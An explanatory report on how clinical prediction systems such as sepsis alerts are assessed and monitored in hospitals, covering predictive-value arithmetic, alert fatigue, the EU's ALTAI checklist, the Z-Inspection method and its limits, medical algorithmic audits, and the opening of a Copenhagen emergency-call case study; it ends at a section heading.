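# Socio-technical assessment and monitoring of clinical AI in use

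## Clinical prediction systems and what a socio-technical assessment examines

A clinical prediction system is software that estimates a patient's risk or condition from clinical data and shows staff a score or an alert. Hospitals use such systems to watch for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cardiac arrest and other kinds of deterioration, and some emergency services run them on incoming calls. Most people who act on the output had no part in building the software. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, describe a typical case in which a system pages a nurse at two in the morning about possible sepsis in a patient who has no fever and looks well. The shift has already brought several such alerts, and someone has to decide within seconds whether to believe this one.

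A socio-technical assessment examines a system together with its users, the people it affects, their routines and the responsible institutions, because an accurate model can still perform badly on a ward. In *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, Khashu (2026) argues that trustworthiness arises only from how people use, monitor and govern a model, and is not a property of the model itself. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, so the claim needs other support, most simply from following one prediction from start to finish.

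### From patient data to outcome

A model that estimates the risk of sepsis, for example, uses temperature and pulse entered by nurses, blood results from the laboratory, and blood oxygen estimated by a clip on the finger (a pulse oximeter). If a nurse enters a reading two hours late, the model correctly calculates the risk, but from the patient's condition two hours earlier. Measurements can also be systematically wrong. Abdelqader and colleagues report that pulse oximeters miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and this error carries over into any model that uses the readings.

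The model computes a score from these data. The score's meaning depends on the label, the recorded outcome that developers trained the model to predict. "Sepsis" in a training set may mean a billing code, a surveillance definition, a clinician's note or a record of treatment, and each choice produces a different model. In a well-known case from 2019, US health systems were using an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help with managing their care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future need. Cost was the wrong label because Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients, largely due to having less access to care. The algorithm therefore picked out too few Black patients, even though its calculations worked as intended.

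The alert threshold is the score above which the system alerts staff. Somebody at the hospital or the supplier has to choose it, and the choice is partly a judgement about values. A lower threshold catches more true cases but sets off more false alarms, so the same model at a different threshold is effectively a different system for staff. A false sepsis alert takes up nursing time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, while a patient may die if a case is missed.

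The alert then has to reach someone who can use it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors often failed to notice passive alerts, such as icons and flags, and quickly dismissed alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of these alerts concerned medication and routine care rather than predicted risk, but a sepsis alert appears on the same screens, to people who have already formed habits in responding to the other alerts.

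A nurse who reads the alert needs an action to take, such as examining the patient, calling a doctor or ordering a test. Abdelqader and colleagues consider a tool unready for practice if nobody can explain what should happen differently when its output appears. Even when there is an action to take, staff may not know the procedure. In *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that George Eliot Hospital in England had started using a system for detecting fractures on X-rays without a clear procedure for cases in which the clinician and the software disagreed.

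Finally, a socio-technical assessment examines the outcome. An alert can count as a correct prediction in a statistical evaluation but do nothing for the patient if it arrives after the doctor has started antibiotics or warns of a decline that no treatment can reverse. Responding to alerts also takes time from other work, often by moving tasks from doctors to nurses or pharmacists without anyone acknowledging it.

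### The basic measures, and why rare events produce mostly false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both measures take the patient's true condition as given, but the nurse with the pager does not know it. She needs to know how likely it is that a patient who triggers an alert has sepsis. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

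PPV depends on sensitivity (*Se*), on specificity (*Sp*) and also on prevalence (*p*), the share of patients who have the event. Correct alerts make up a fraction *Se* × *p* of all patients. False alerts make up a fraction (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*). Therefore

$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)\times(1 - p)}$$

Now take an event with 1% prevalence and a system with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which most people would call a good one. Among 10,000 patients the numbers come out like this:

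| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 85 | 297 | 382 |
| No alert | 15 | 9,603 | 9,618 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 85/382, or about 22%. Staff receive roughly seven false alerts for every two correct ones, although the system classifies almost 97% of patients correctly. (Software that never alerted anybody would classify 99% correctly, which is why overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events.)

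False alerts outnumber correct ones because 3% of the 9,900 patients without the event is more than 85% of the 100 patients with it. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a model that caught all 100 cases at the same specificity would still have a PPV of only 25%. For half of the alerts to be correct at 85% sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. PPV also depends on prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be 76% in a unit where 10% of patients have the event, so a PPV from one ward is a poor guide to the PPV in another.

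Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them will have the event. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers usually report discrimination as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A model that predicts twice every patient's true risk has the same AUC as one that predicts the true risks, but an alert threshold of 10% will flag patients whose true risk is 5%. Abdelqader and colleagues regard calibration as at least as important as discrimination, and note that researchers often neglect it.

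### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many that were false or useless. A PPV of 22%, at which 78% of alerts are false, can easily cause it. Newton and colleagues found that alert fatigue is a matter of degree and can occur at several points. A doctor may fail to notice the alert, recognise it by its colour and title and read no further, assume from memory that it is irrelevant, or dismiss it out of habit. Some of the doctors described nearly the opposite problem, in which alerts tired them because each took real effort to interpret. A redesign that helps with one of these problems may do little for the others.

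Evidence that the number of alerts itself matters is suggestive but not strong. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts caused these differences. Override rates are also hard to interpret because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes, a nurse may override an alert that duplicates an earlier one or do so as a sound clinical decision.

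Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing judgement, gives an example of an error of omission: a novice notices a patient getting subtly worse but puts off reporting it because the software has flagged nothing. Abdelqader and colleagues cite mammography experiments in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, the least experienced most.

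Fatigued staff give the output too little weight and biased staff give it too much, so a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Suppose the hospital in the example raises its threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 99.5%. Among 10,000 patients, the number of alerts drops from 382 to about 110, and more than half are now correct, which should ease fatigue. But the system now misses 40 cases instead of 15, so the absence of an alert is less reliable just when staff have better reason to trust the system. Training can have a similar effect, since warning staff that the system is often wrong gives a tired nurse another reason to dismiss the next alert. Both problems can exist on one ward and even in one person, who may dismiss alerts but still feel reassured when there are none.

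### The EU guidelines and the ALTAI checklist

How many missed cases a hospital should accept for fewer interruptions is an ethical question as well as a technical one. Several assessments of clinical AI in Europe have taken their ethical terms from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission had set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from civil society, academia and industry, and the group presented the guidelines in April 2019. In them, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and how it reaches its results). From these the group derived seven requirements:

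1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: accuracy, reliability, resistance to attack and a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: protection of personal data, good data quality and control over access.
4. Transparency: traceable decisions, explanations that suit their audience and openness about the system's limits.
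5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and the involvement of those affected.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: auditability, reporting of harm, open handling of trade-offs and a means of redress.

To make the requirements usable, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote a list of questions, tested it with more than 350 stakeholders and published the final version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). Organisations use it to assess their own AI systems. The group's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The team works through seven sections, one for each requirement. Some questions only describe the system, others generate recommendations,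 and in others the team rates its own compliance. The web tool produces a diagram of the ratings and a list of recommendations, which only the organisation can see. The group does not guarantee that a system with good ratings meets the requirements.

The guidelines were never binding, but they remain influential. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes several of the same requirements legal duties for high-risk systems. Its recital 27, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, restates the group's requirements.

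### What a general checklist leaves unexamined

The group wrote ALTAI for AI of every kind, so some of its questions fit particular systems poorly. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) looked back on assessments of four healthcare systems and one for environmental monitoring. Many of ALTAI's questions on robustness concerned cyberattacks, but the devices they examined had no internet connection. Questions on accessibility for a varied public meant little for tools that only a small group of specialists would use. Their more serious objection is that ALTAI includes no step for testing an organisation's claim that its system is accurate and fair. They developed a rival method, Z-Inspection, in which outside experts examine one system in its setting, so they have an interest in the comparison, but they still recommend ALTAI as a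 starting point.

Others who used the list viewed it more favourably, though their results support part of the criticism. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied it to three pilot projects in care for older people, and the participants found it reliable and easy to use. The tool produced 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness alone. It also recommended that all three projects enter competitions for reducing the environmental impact of AI, which does little to help a team decide who answers an alert at night. *E-LENS (2025)* adds that most of the questions allow only a yes or no answer.

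The result also depends on who fills in the list. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes using ALTAI in a project on Parkinson's disease. Ten of the project's developers and data scientists rated the importance of each topic as low, medium or high, and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale that ran up to 10. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were in the top group, with averages between 7.1 and 8.4. Effects on work and skills averaged 4.8. Ten people from one project cannot represent the field. No clinicians or patients took part, which matters because nurses would probably have given a different score to the effect of a new alert on their work.

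ALTAI does address the human side. Two of the pilots for older people received advice on over-reliance and on training for the staff who supervise the system. But its questions are too general to show whether human oversight works in practice. A hospital can truthfully answer that a human oversees its sepsis alerts even if that person has half a minute to assess an alert, eleven other patients and no say over the alert threshold. To find this out, an assessor has to ask how many alerts a nurse gets per shift and how many are correct, and then talk to nurses about how they respond.

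### An assessment at one moment and continuous monitoring

Even a thorough assessment describes a system only as it was on certain dates. Patients, laboratory equipment, record-keeping and treatment all change afterwards, and this drift can make a model's predictions worse. The share of alerts that are correct can also fall while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If prevalence in the earlier example falls from 1% to 0.5%, the PPV drops from 22% to about 12%, and the nurses will notice before anyone who looks only at the AUC. Vetter and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness requires continuous monitoring, and Abdelqader and colleagues report that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they deploy.

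An assessment brings people together to ask whether the system should exist in this form, whom it might harm and who is accountable for it, whereas monitoring tracks chosen measures over time. Abdelqader and colleagues would include the number of alerts, patterns of overrides, time to action, changes in treatment, patient outcomes and differences between groups of patients. Monitoring can only detect what someone chose to record, and an assessment is one way to decide what to record. Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to act on the figures, which for Khashu includes the power to suspend or retire a system.

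Monitoring and rules for stopping the system were the weakest part of the preparation at George Eliot Hospital. Adesuyi and colleagues retrospectively scored how much of a readiness checklist the fracture system and a second system, for prostate scans, had met when each went live or began its pilot. Both had met every item on information governance, but the fracture system had met 40% of the items on monitoring and stopping rules, and the prostate system 20%. Staff worked out their monitoring arrangements only as problems came up. The percentages are rough because the hospital's own team gave the scores, using a checklist it had derived from the same two projects.

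## The Z-Inspection process step by step

In Z-Inspection, outside experts examine an AI system together with the organisation responsible for it. The method grew out of a university research project in Frankfurt under the computer scientist Roberto Zicari. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) published it in *Z-Inspection®* after two and a half years of research, which puts its origin in 2018, though *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a European Commission article on the Interoperable Europe Portal, dates it to 2019.

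The Frankfurt researchers first tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system on their own. According to Vetter and colleagues, they could examine the software but lacked the medical knowledge to assess its purpose, and often could not tell what ethical problems a technical fault might cause. So they brought in specialists from other fields and worked out a procedure for briefing them and collecting their concerns. The Frankfurt Big Data Lab's early announcement, *Z-inspection*, names a cardiology system as the first real case.

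The Z-Inspection process has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. The team keeps a log throughout. A team can carry out the process at any stage from a system's first design to its retirement.

### Set-up: who takes part and what they examine

The assessors first settle some preconditions with the use-case owner, the organisation or team responsible for developing or deploying the system. They establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether anyone important has been left out of the assessment, and whether a team will come back later. They also agree on how to treat the owner's intellectual property. Some owners ask for non-disclosure agreements or limits on what the team may publish, which may keep other hospitals from learning some of the findings.

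The Frankfurt lab's early rules did not allow an inspection to start if the inspectors might be biased or had a conflict of interest with the organisation under inspection. If the conflict was with the vendor of a tool they meant to use, the inspection could go ahead with restrictions on that tool. Vetter and colleagues later added rules for systems built by an outside company. The company may not join the assessment team, and the system's owner must declare that it has no involvement with the company that could create a conflict. In some cases the assessors had no contact with the company and sent every question through the owner. Vetter and colleagues adopted these rules after assessing a system that was already on sale, where they thought the original developers had too much at stake to take part.

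The developers of the method recommend a team of 10 to 20 experts. A smaller team is likely to lack some of the necessary knowledge, and a larger one spends too much time on communication. They give this example of an efficient team, with 15 members:

| Role | Number | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Coordinates the work and the reports |
| Rapporteur | 1 | Takes minutes and organises information |
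| Use-case owners | 2 | Explain the system and supply evidence |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | 3 | Check that the system addresses a well-stated problem |
| Technical experts | 3 | Examine the model, the data and the evaluation |
| Representative of end users | 1 | Speaks for the people who will use the system |
| Ethicists | 2 | Help the others recognise ethical problems |
| Legal experts | 2 | Warn of liability, privacy and discrimination problems |

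Skills should matter more than availability when choosing team members. Experts who join late can unbalance a team, although sometimes a gap in knowledge becomes clear only later. The example includes no patients. Vetter and colleagues do list representatives of affected people among the roles a team requires, and they write that patient representatives filled this role in their healthcare cases. But in discussing the method's limitations, they also say that future healthcare assessments would benefit from including such representatives, so it is unclear how much patients have taken part.

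Having only one place for end users could also be a problem. In most past healthcare cases the users were medical specialists, so the domain experts could speak for them. For a sepsis alert, the team might include three doctors and only one nurse, who would have to represent everyone who responds to the alert.

The last task in set-up is to decide which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine, and to state what the assessment will leave out. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes this step for the one non-medical system in the series, which maps grass on heathland from satellite images for the Dutch province of Fryslân. Invading grass is a sign of nitrogen pollution, a politically sensitive subject in the Netherlands, and the team was tempted to evaluate the government's nitrogen policy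 as well. It assessed only the use of the maps for monitoring nature, and warned that decisions about individuals, such as whether a farm gets a permit, would need special consideration.

### Assess: scenarios, claims and evidence

The assess phase begins with socio-technical scenarios, which describe how particular people would use the system in a particular place. They cover the system's aim, the people involved and what they expect of one another, the working routine, the technology and the wider context. The team writes them over several workshops, where the owners present the system and answer questions. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports four online workshops, with 8 to 29 participants each, for the Copenhagen system that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls. After the workshops, team members review a written summary and add questions for the owners about anything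 still unclear.

The owners know the system best, but Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control how its intended use was described, sometimes without any experience of its wider effects. The team therefore asks them for verifiable claims, which are precise statements about what the system can do, supported by facts. Owners must also explain what vague terms such as "fair" mean for their system, because a lawyer and a data scientist may understand them differently.

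The assessors organise this material using the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, which comes from work on making the case that a system is safe or dependable. A claim is a statement that may be true or false. Evidence is the data or documents offered in support, and the argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The assessors break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check.

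Suppose a hospital claims that its sepsis alerts lead to earlier treatment. This depends on at least three narrower claims:

1. The system flags most sepsis cases in this hospital at the alert threshold in use. The evidence would be local records that compare alerts with confirmed cases.
2. The alerts arrive before doctors have started treatment. The evidence would be the times of alerts and of first antibiotic doses.
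3. Staff act on the alerts. The evidence would be response times, along with observation of the ward.

The argument is that an early alert leads to earlier treatment if staff respond to it. A high AUC from the supplier's own tests weakly supports the first claim and does not support the other two. With evidence for all three, the hospital would still have to show that patients got treatment sooner than they would have without the system.

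In the Fryslân assessment, for example, one question was whether satellite images could invade anyone's privacy. The technical experts established that each pixel covered at least ten metres, too coarse to show an identifiable person, so the ethics group could drop the concern. According to the Interoperable Europe Portal, the technical group also found that the system's maps were 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people. But checks on the ground took place only once every 12 years, so the group could not reliably estimate how robust the system was.

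When experts reach opposite conclusions and each cite peer-reviewed studies, the team records both views. Experts disagreed in this way during the design of a tool that helps dermatologists understand an AI's assessment of skin lesions. Vetter and colleagues report that the discussion led the tool's owners to reconsider and refine its main goal.

### Issues in the assessors' own words

Once the scenarios are written, the team looks for ethical, technical, legal or clinical problems, called issues in Z-Inspection. Assessors record these in their own words, which Vetter and colleagues call an open vocabulary. For example, a radiologist does not have to work out which ethical principle is at stake before writing that the output does not match how radiologists grade an image.

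At first, a mixed group did this work, but for larger teams Vetter and colleagues found it more effective to form working groups of people with similar backgrounds, such as doctors, machine learning experts or lawyers. Each group writes a preliminary report independently, so that the groups do not influence one another, and finishes it after the whole team has commented. Technical experts might ask whether the training data were varied enough, while domain experts might ask whether a competent doctor would have reached the same result. The owners are available early on, partly because important evidence might otherwise appear only at the end.

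Some issues involve a tension, which is a conflict between two values that arises from a system's design or use. To help assessors with no training in ethics, the team uses a catalogue of eight tensions that Whittlestone and others published in 2019. These include accuracy against fairness, privacy against transparency, and convenience against dignity. Whittlestone and others also suggest looking for winners and losers, conflicts between the short and the long term, and local benefits that have wider harms.

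The team then decides by consensus which of three kinds of tension it has found, and each kind leads to a different recommendation. A sepsis system could raise all three, as in these invented examples:

| Kind of tension | Meaning | Recommendation to the owner | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dilemma | The values conflict and no option satisfies both | Acknowledge the conflict, and openly explain and justify the trade-off | Time that a nurse spends on a possible case is time taken from another patient |
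| Dilemma in practice | The conflict comes from present limits in technology, data or resources | Improve the system, for example with more data, further validation or better ways for users to report problems | The model is less accurate for a group with few patients in the training data |
| False dilemma | A further option avoids the conflict | Adopt that option | Staff want short alerts and also full explanations, so the alert gives the main reason and links to the rest |

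The choice of category determines how much the owner has to do, and a true dilemma requires the least. If the team decides that unequal accuracy between groups is unavoidable, the owner only has to be open about it. If the team calls the same problem a dilemma in practice, the owner has to collect more data or test the model further. Owners sit in on the discussion and will often prefer the category that means less work, so the team needs technical experts who can say whether a better model is feasible.

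### Mapping issues to the guidelines and combining the lists

Mapping means assigning each issue to the principles and requirements of an ethics framework, usually the EU guidelines. Assessors first describe issues in their own words, then restate them in the framework's fixed vocabulary so that people from different fields can compare findings. In one example from Vetter and colleagues, assessors wrote that it was hard to see how an X-ray had led to the system's score. They mapped this to three of the seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency.

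Vetter and colleagues recommend using the guidelines' seven requirements for this step, because the four principles proved too coarse and the sub-requirements gave assessors too many options. The original method had two more requirements, on respect for the values of modern Western democracy and on avoiding the concentration of power. A team can also replace the EU guidelines with other principles, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's.

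People with different backgrounds often map the same issue differently. Vetter and colleagues consider this a strength, since each mapping can bring out another side of the problem. But it also means little can be inferred from the number of issues under a heading. If one hospital's assessment lists nine fairness issues and another's lists four, the difference may only reflect who did the mapping.

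Finally, a group with members from every working group merges the lists into one and has to agree on the result. They can do this by hand if there are fewer than about ten issues. It is much harder when groups have described the same problem in different terms. For a system in Brescia that scores lung damage on X-rays, the team needed language-processing software to find the overlaps among more than 50 issues.

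### Resolve: recommendations and ethical maintenance

In the resolve phase, the team gives the owner recommendations, which may cover appropriate use, ways to reduce risks, or redress for people the system harms. The recommendations can extend beyond the software. For example, when discussing AI developed during a pandemic, one ethics group weighed the need to train a model quickly against the usual procedures for informed consent, and recommended a policy to protect patients' rights in such emergencies.

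The resolve phase can also include what the developers call ethical maintenance, which means monitoring whether a system remains trustworthy after deployment. Vetter and colleagues point out that, apart from drift, software libraries change and staff may use the output in ways the engineers did not expect. One early benefit of this monitoring is up-to-date documentation of the system's past and present states, which also helps when replacing it.

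It is much less clear how to do ethical maintenance. Vetter and colleagues do not specify what to measure, how often, or who should do the work, so a hospital would have to decide these details for itself. They also say that Z-Inspection is less suited to continuous auditing, and the Interoperable Europe Portal still lists continuous monitoring after deployment as a subject for future work.

### Limits that the developers admit

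Z-Inspection is voluntary and non-binding. It relies on the owner to request the assessment, provide the information and carry out the recommendations. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that owners may have reasons to withhold information or ignore the results. The hospitals most likely to volunteer may also be the ones that already take these problems seriously.

Many of the steps are subjective, especially mapping and consolidation, and a team can miss a problem that no member knows enough to recognise. Past teams had no experts in human behaviour, human–machine interaction or interface design. This is a serious gap for clinical alerts, because these experts study how users come to ignore warnings or follow wrong advice. The teams still found some problems of this kind and sometimes recommended further study.

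The experts are unpaid volunteers, so they take no money from owners, but the time they give and the quality of their work vary. The assessments that Vetter and colleagues reviewed did not include code reviews, security reviews or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) because there were not enough qualified people. Without these reviews, a team can check whether an owner's evidence fits its claims, but will probably miss a programming error that the owner also missed. Access was better in Fryslân, where the technical group received a repository with the code and data.

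The process would also not be easy to apply to every system in a large hospital. Staff in Fryslân found it intensive and time-consuming, and suggested guidelines for deciding when a full assessment is worth the effort. Boonstra and colleagues consider the process most suitable for high-risk systems.

### Whether "independent" is the right word

Descriptions of the same assessment can differ on whether it was independent or a self-assessment. The abstract of *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* attributes the Copenhagen assessment to "an independent team". The OECD's catalogue of tools, which the OECD does not vet, has an entry titled *Z-Inspection®* with an excerpt from the same paper that describes the assessment as a self-assessment that independent experts carried out jointly with others. Vetter and colleagues write that all five assessments were self-assessments together with the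 owners, but later describe the method's record as one of independent third-party assessments.

The outside experts are independent in some respects. The owner does not pay them, and its supplier cannot join the team. But the owner asks for the assessment, provides most of the evidence and has seats on the team. In Copenhagen, two people who had initiated the technology took part in the workshops and co-wrote *To explain or not to explain?*. This seems inconsistent with the Frankfurt lab's early rule against conflicts of interest, unless the owners do not count as inspectors.

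Seoul National University's Trustworthy AI Lab names Merck, Roche and Zurich Insurance among the supporters of the first World Z-Inspection Conference. Anyone reading an assessment of one of these companies' products would want to know about this support, although it is different from payment by the owner of an assessed system.

"Joint assessment with outside experts" would describe Z-Inspection more accurately. Owners who take part may share and learn more than they would under a hostile inspection, which helps improve the system. But for a regulator or patient who wants to know whether the system is safe, the owner's role makes a favourable result less convincing. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review, though here the system's owners attend the reviewers' meetings.

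### Whether owners act on the recommendations

Vetter and colleagues say that how to get owners to act on recommendations is an open question. The best evidence that any owner has done so comes from Fryslân. Boonstra and colleagues report that the province ranked the technical recommendations by impact and complexity and had already carried out several. It wrote a model card (a short document on how a model works and how well it performs), defined the measures for judging results, and began to report how accuracy changed in places and years outside the training data.

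These are specific changes, and the last would be useful in any hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere. However, the province helped to write the report, the system is not medical, and policymakers were not using it at the time, partly because of concerns the assessment had raised. The Interoperable Europe Portal still lists the system as in development. There appears to be no comparable account of an owner carrying out the recommendations for a clinical system already in use. Z-Inspection changed the dermatology tool's goal, but that tool was still being designed.

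Members of the initiative make a stronger claim in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025), writing that the process has led to better alignment with ethical principles and more trust among stakeholders. They cite the initiative's own work in support, but concede that there is little empirical evidence on how such assessments affect a system's long-term performance or public trust in clinical use. By the initiative's own standard of claims and evidence, the claim that Z-Inspection improves patient care remains unsupported.

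### The medical algorithmic audit and checkbox ethics

Other methods begin with the ways a system can go wrong. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed a framework for finding errors in medical AI before they harm patients. Such systems can learn misleading patterns from their training data and work poorly in a new hospital, and the errors may go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. In their framework, the auditor considers what errors could occur in a given clinical task, what might cause them and what the consequences would be.

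The auditor then tests for them in three ways to find failure modes, the conditions under which a system repeatedly fails. Exploratory error analysis means looking for patterns in the system's mistakes. Subgroup testing compares its performance in different groups of patients, and adversarial testing uses difficult inputs to provoke failures. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) describes an audit of a hip fracture detection system that found several such failure modes before any clinical use. The audit also found that sensitivity fell at the threshold the developers had set in advance. A conversation about values would not have revealed this drop, and an overall AUC could have hidden it.

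For the sepsis system, this kind of audit could show that the model misses many cases among patients whose medication lowers their temperature. A Z-Inspection team might ask whether nurses have time to respond, who chose the threshold, and whether the hospital should use such a system at all. The audit needs access to the system and suitable test data, while Z-Inspection needs experts and the cooperation of the system's owner. A hospital with the resources for both could use the scenarios from Z-Inspection to decide which failures to test for first.

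Somebody also has to act on the audit's results. Liu and colleagues want users and developers to share responsibility for audits and safety monitoring. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says health staff can use the findings to make a system safer or to withdraw it. A hospital that shares this responsibility with its supplier would need a contract that gives it access to the necessary information.

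Neither method is an established standard. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview of Z-Inspection and several other procedures, found that well-established standards for auditing AI had not yet emerged. Many tools exist. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) counted 703 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools in March 2024. They examined 17 reviews of practical approaches to AI ethics, eight of them specific to health, and found few tools for monitoring systems after deployment. Common obstacles were the skill and effort many approaches require and the lack of any measure of whether they work.

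Z-Inspection has no checklist, so it avoids checkbox ethics in the literal sense. Brodersen and colleagues see its resistance to simplification as its main strength, and warn that superficial compliance can become ethics washing, which means using ethical language to make a system look better than it is. The other criticisms apply to Z-Inspection with some force. It requires a lot of skill and time, and nobody has established how to measure its success. An open discussion can also serve as ethics washing if a system's owner advertises the assessment and then ignores the recommendations. The Frankfurt lab's early plan for a "Z Inspected" brand would have added to that risk. Vetter and colleagues now stress that the initiative does not certify anything.

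### Adding a human rights assessment

Two later projects combined the process with an assessment of human rights. In Fryslân the team used a Dutch government tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. Its users follow seven steps to identify the affected rights and relevant laws, judge how serious any infringement is, and ask whether the algorithm's purpose justifies it. To avoid repeating work, the team used only the questions from two steps, on which rights the system affects and how seriously. It found the tool's four-level scale of seriousness too complicated and discussed ways to reduce the risks instead. It also considered rights the system might promote, such as the right to a healthy environment, but treated that benefit as a claim that needed evidence.

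Boonstra and colleagues found that the rights assessment and the ethical assessment brought out different issues. A rights assessment stays close to existing law and to duties that courts can enforce, while an ethical assessment is broader and can consider effects on personal autonomy that do not break the law. A narrow rights assessment may therefore miss ethical problems, but a very broad one can weaken the legal meaning of a right.

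In the second project, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*) examined XPRS, software from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and XPRS shows how much each gene and variant contributes to the total. The team aimed to improve the tool's design, and treated the initial design as a claim to test against scenarios and evidence. The technical group judged that the tool was not ready for clinical use.

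One working group covered medicine, one covered technology, and a third covered ethics, law and human rights. The third group added the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, a structured way of assessing the risks and effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also applied the human rights standards that bind South Korea, reported rights issues separately from ethical ones, and compared HUDERIA with Z-Inspection. The project reviewed Korean data protection, medical device and AI laws that might apply, but did not give advice on compliance. Beuthan and colleagues say earlier Z-Inspection design projects had not included such a human rights assessment.

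The medical group's main objection was that nobody had clearly defined how the tool would be used, including who would consult the score, at what point in a patient's care, and what decision would follow. Nobody had tested whether the explanations helped doctors talk with patients, and even a correct display of genes and variants can be of little use in a short consultation. The developers had built the tool on data from Korean and Japanese cohorts, so its results might be misleading for people of other ancestries. The group also questioned whether the system processed more genetic data than it needed.

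These findings are useful to a design team, which can still change the tool's purpose, displays and use of data fairly easily. But they are predictions about a tool that no clinic had deployed, so the project cannot show how doctors would respond to the scores or whether patients would benefit. Its human rights assessment likewise covers only possible effects. The project was also not fully independent, because Zicari, who led it, belonged to the same graduate school as the tool's developers.

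## A Copenhagen system that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls

In autumn 2020, the emergency medical service in Copenhagen began using software that analyses emergency calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher if the caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. Unusually for a clinical prediction system, the same model has gone through a study on recorded calls, a randomised trial and a Z-Inspection assessment. In both the recorded-call study and the trial, it flagged more arrests than the dispatchers recognised. But dispatchers in the trial did not recognise significantly more arrests with the alerts than without them.

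### The dispatcher's task

A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else has to call, often a relative. From the caller's answers, the dispatcher has to work out that the heart has stopped, explain how to give chest compressions, and send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with each minute without resuscitation. Many patients gasp for a while after they collapse (agonal breathing), and bystanders easily mistake this for normal breathing.

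Most of the dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics, all with six weeks of training for the job. The Z-Inspection team's 2021 report, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, gives their number as about 65. Cardiac arrests make up about 1% of calls, so each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year. Before the system was in use, dispatchers missed about a quarter of these arrests.

The project began in 2016. According to *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a slide presentation by the regional service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, researchers there had just reviewed about 1,300 cardiac arrest calls to learn how the ones staff had missed differed from the rest. They then met Corti, a new Danish company whose speech software could find patterns in calls. The slides show a mock-up alert that gives a probability of over 90% and advises starting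 chest compressions. They also list survival among the outcomes the researchers planned to study. In the later trial, fewer than one in five alerts was correct, and neither published study measured survival.

### From the call to the alert

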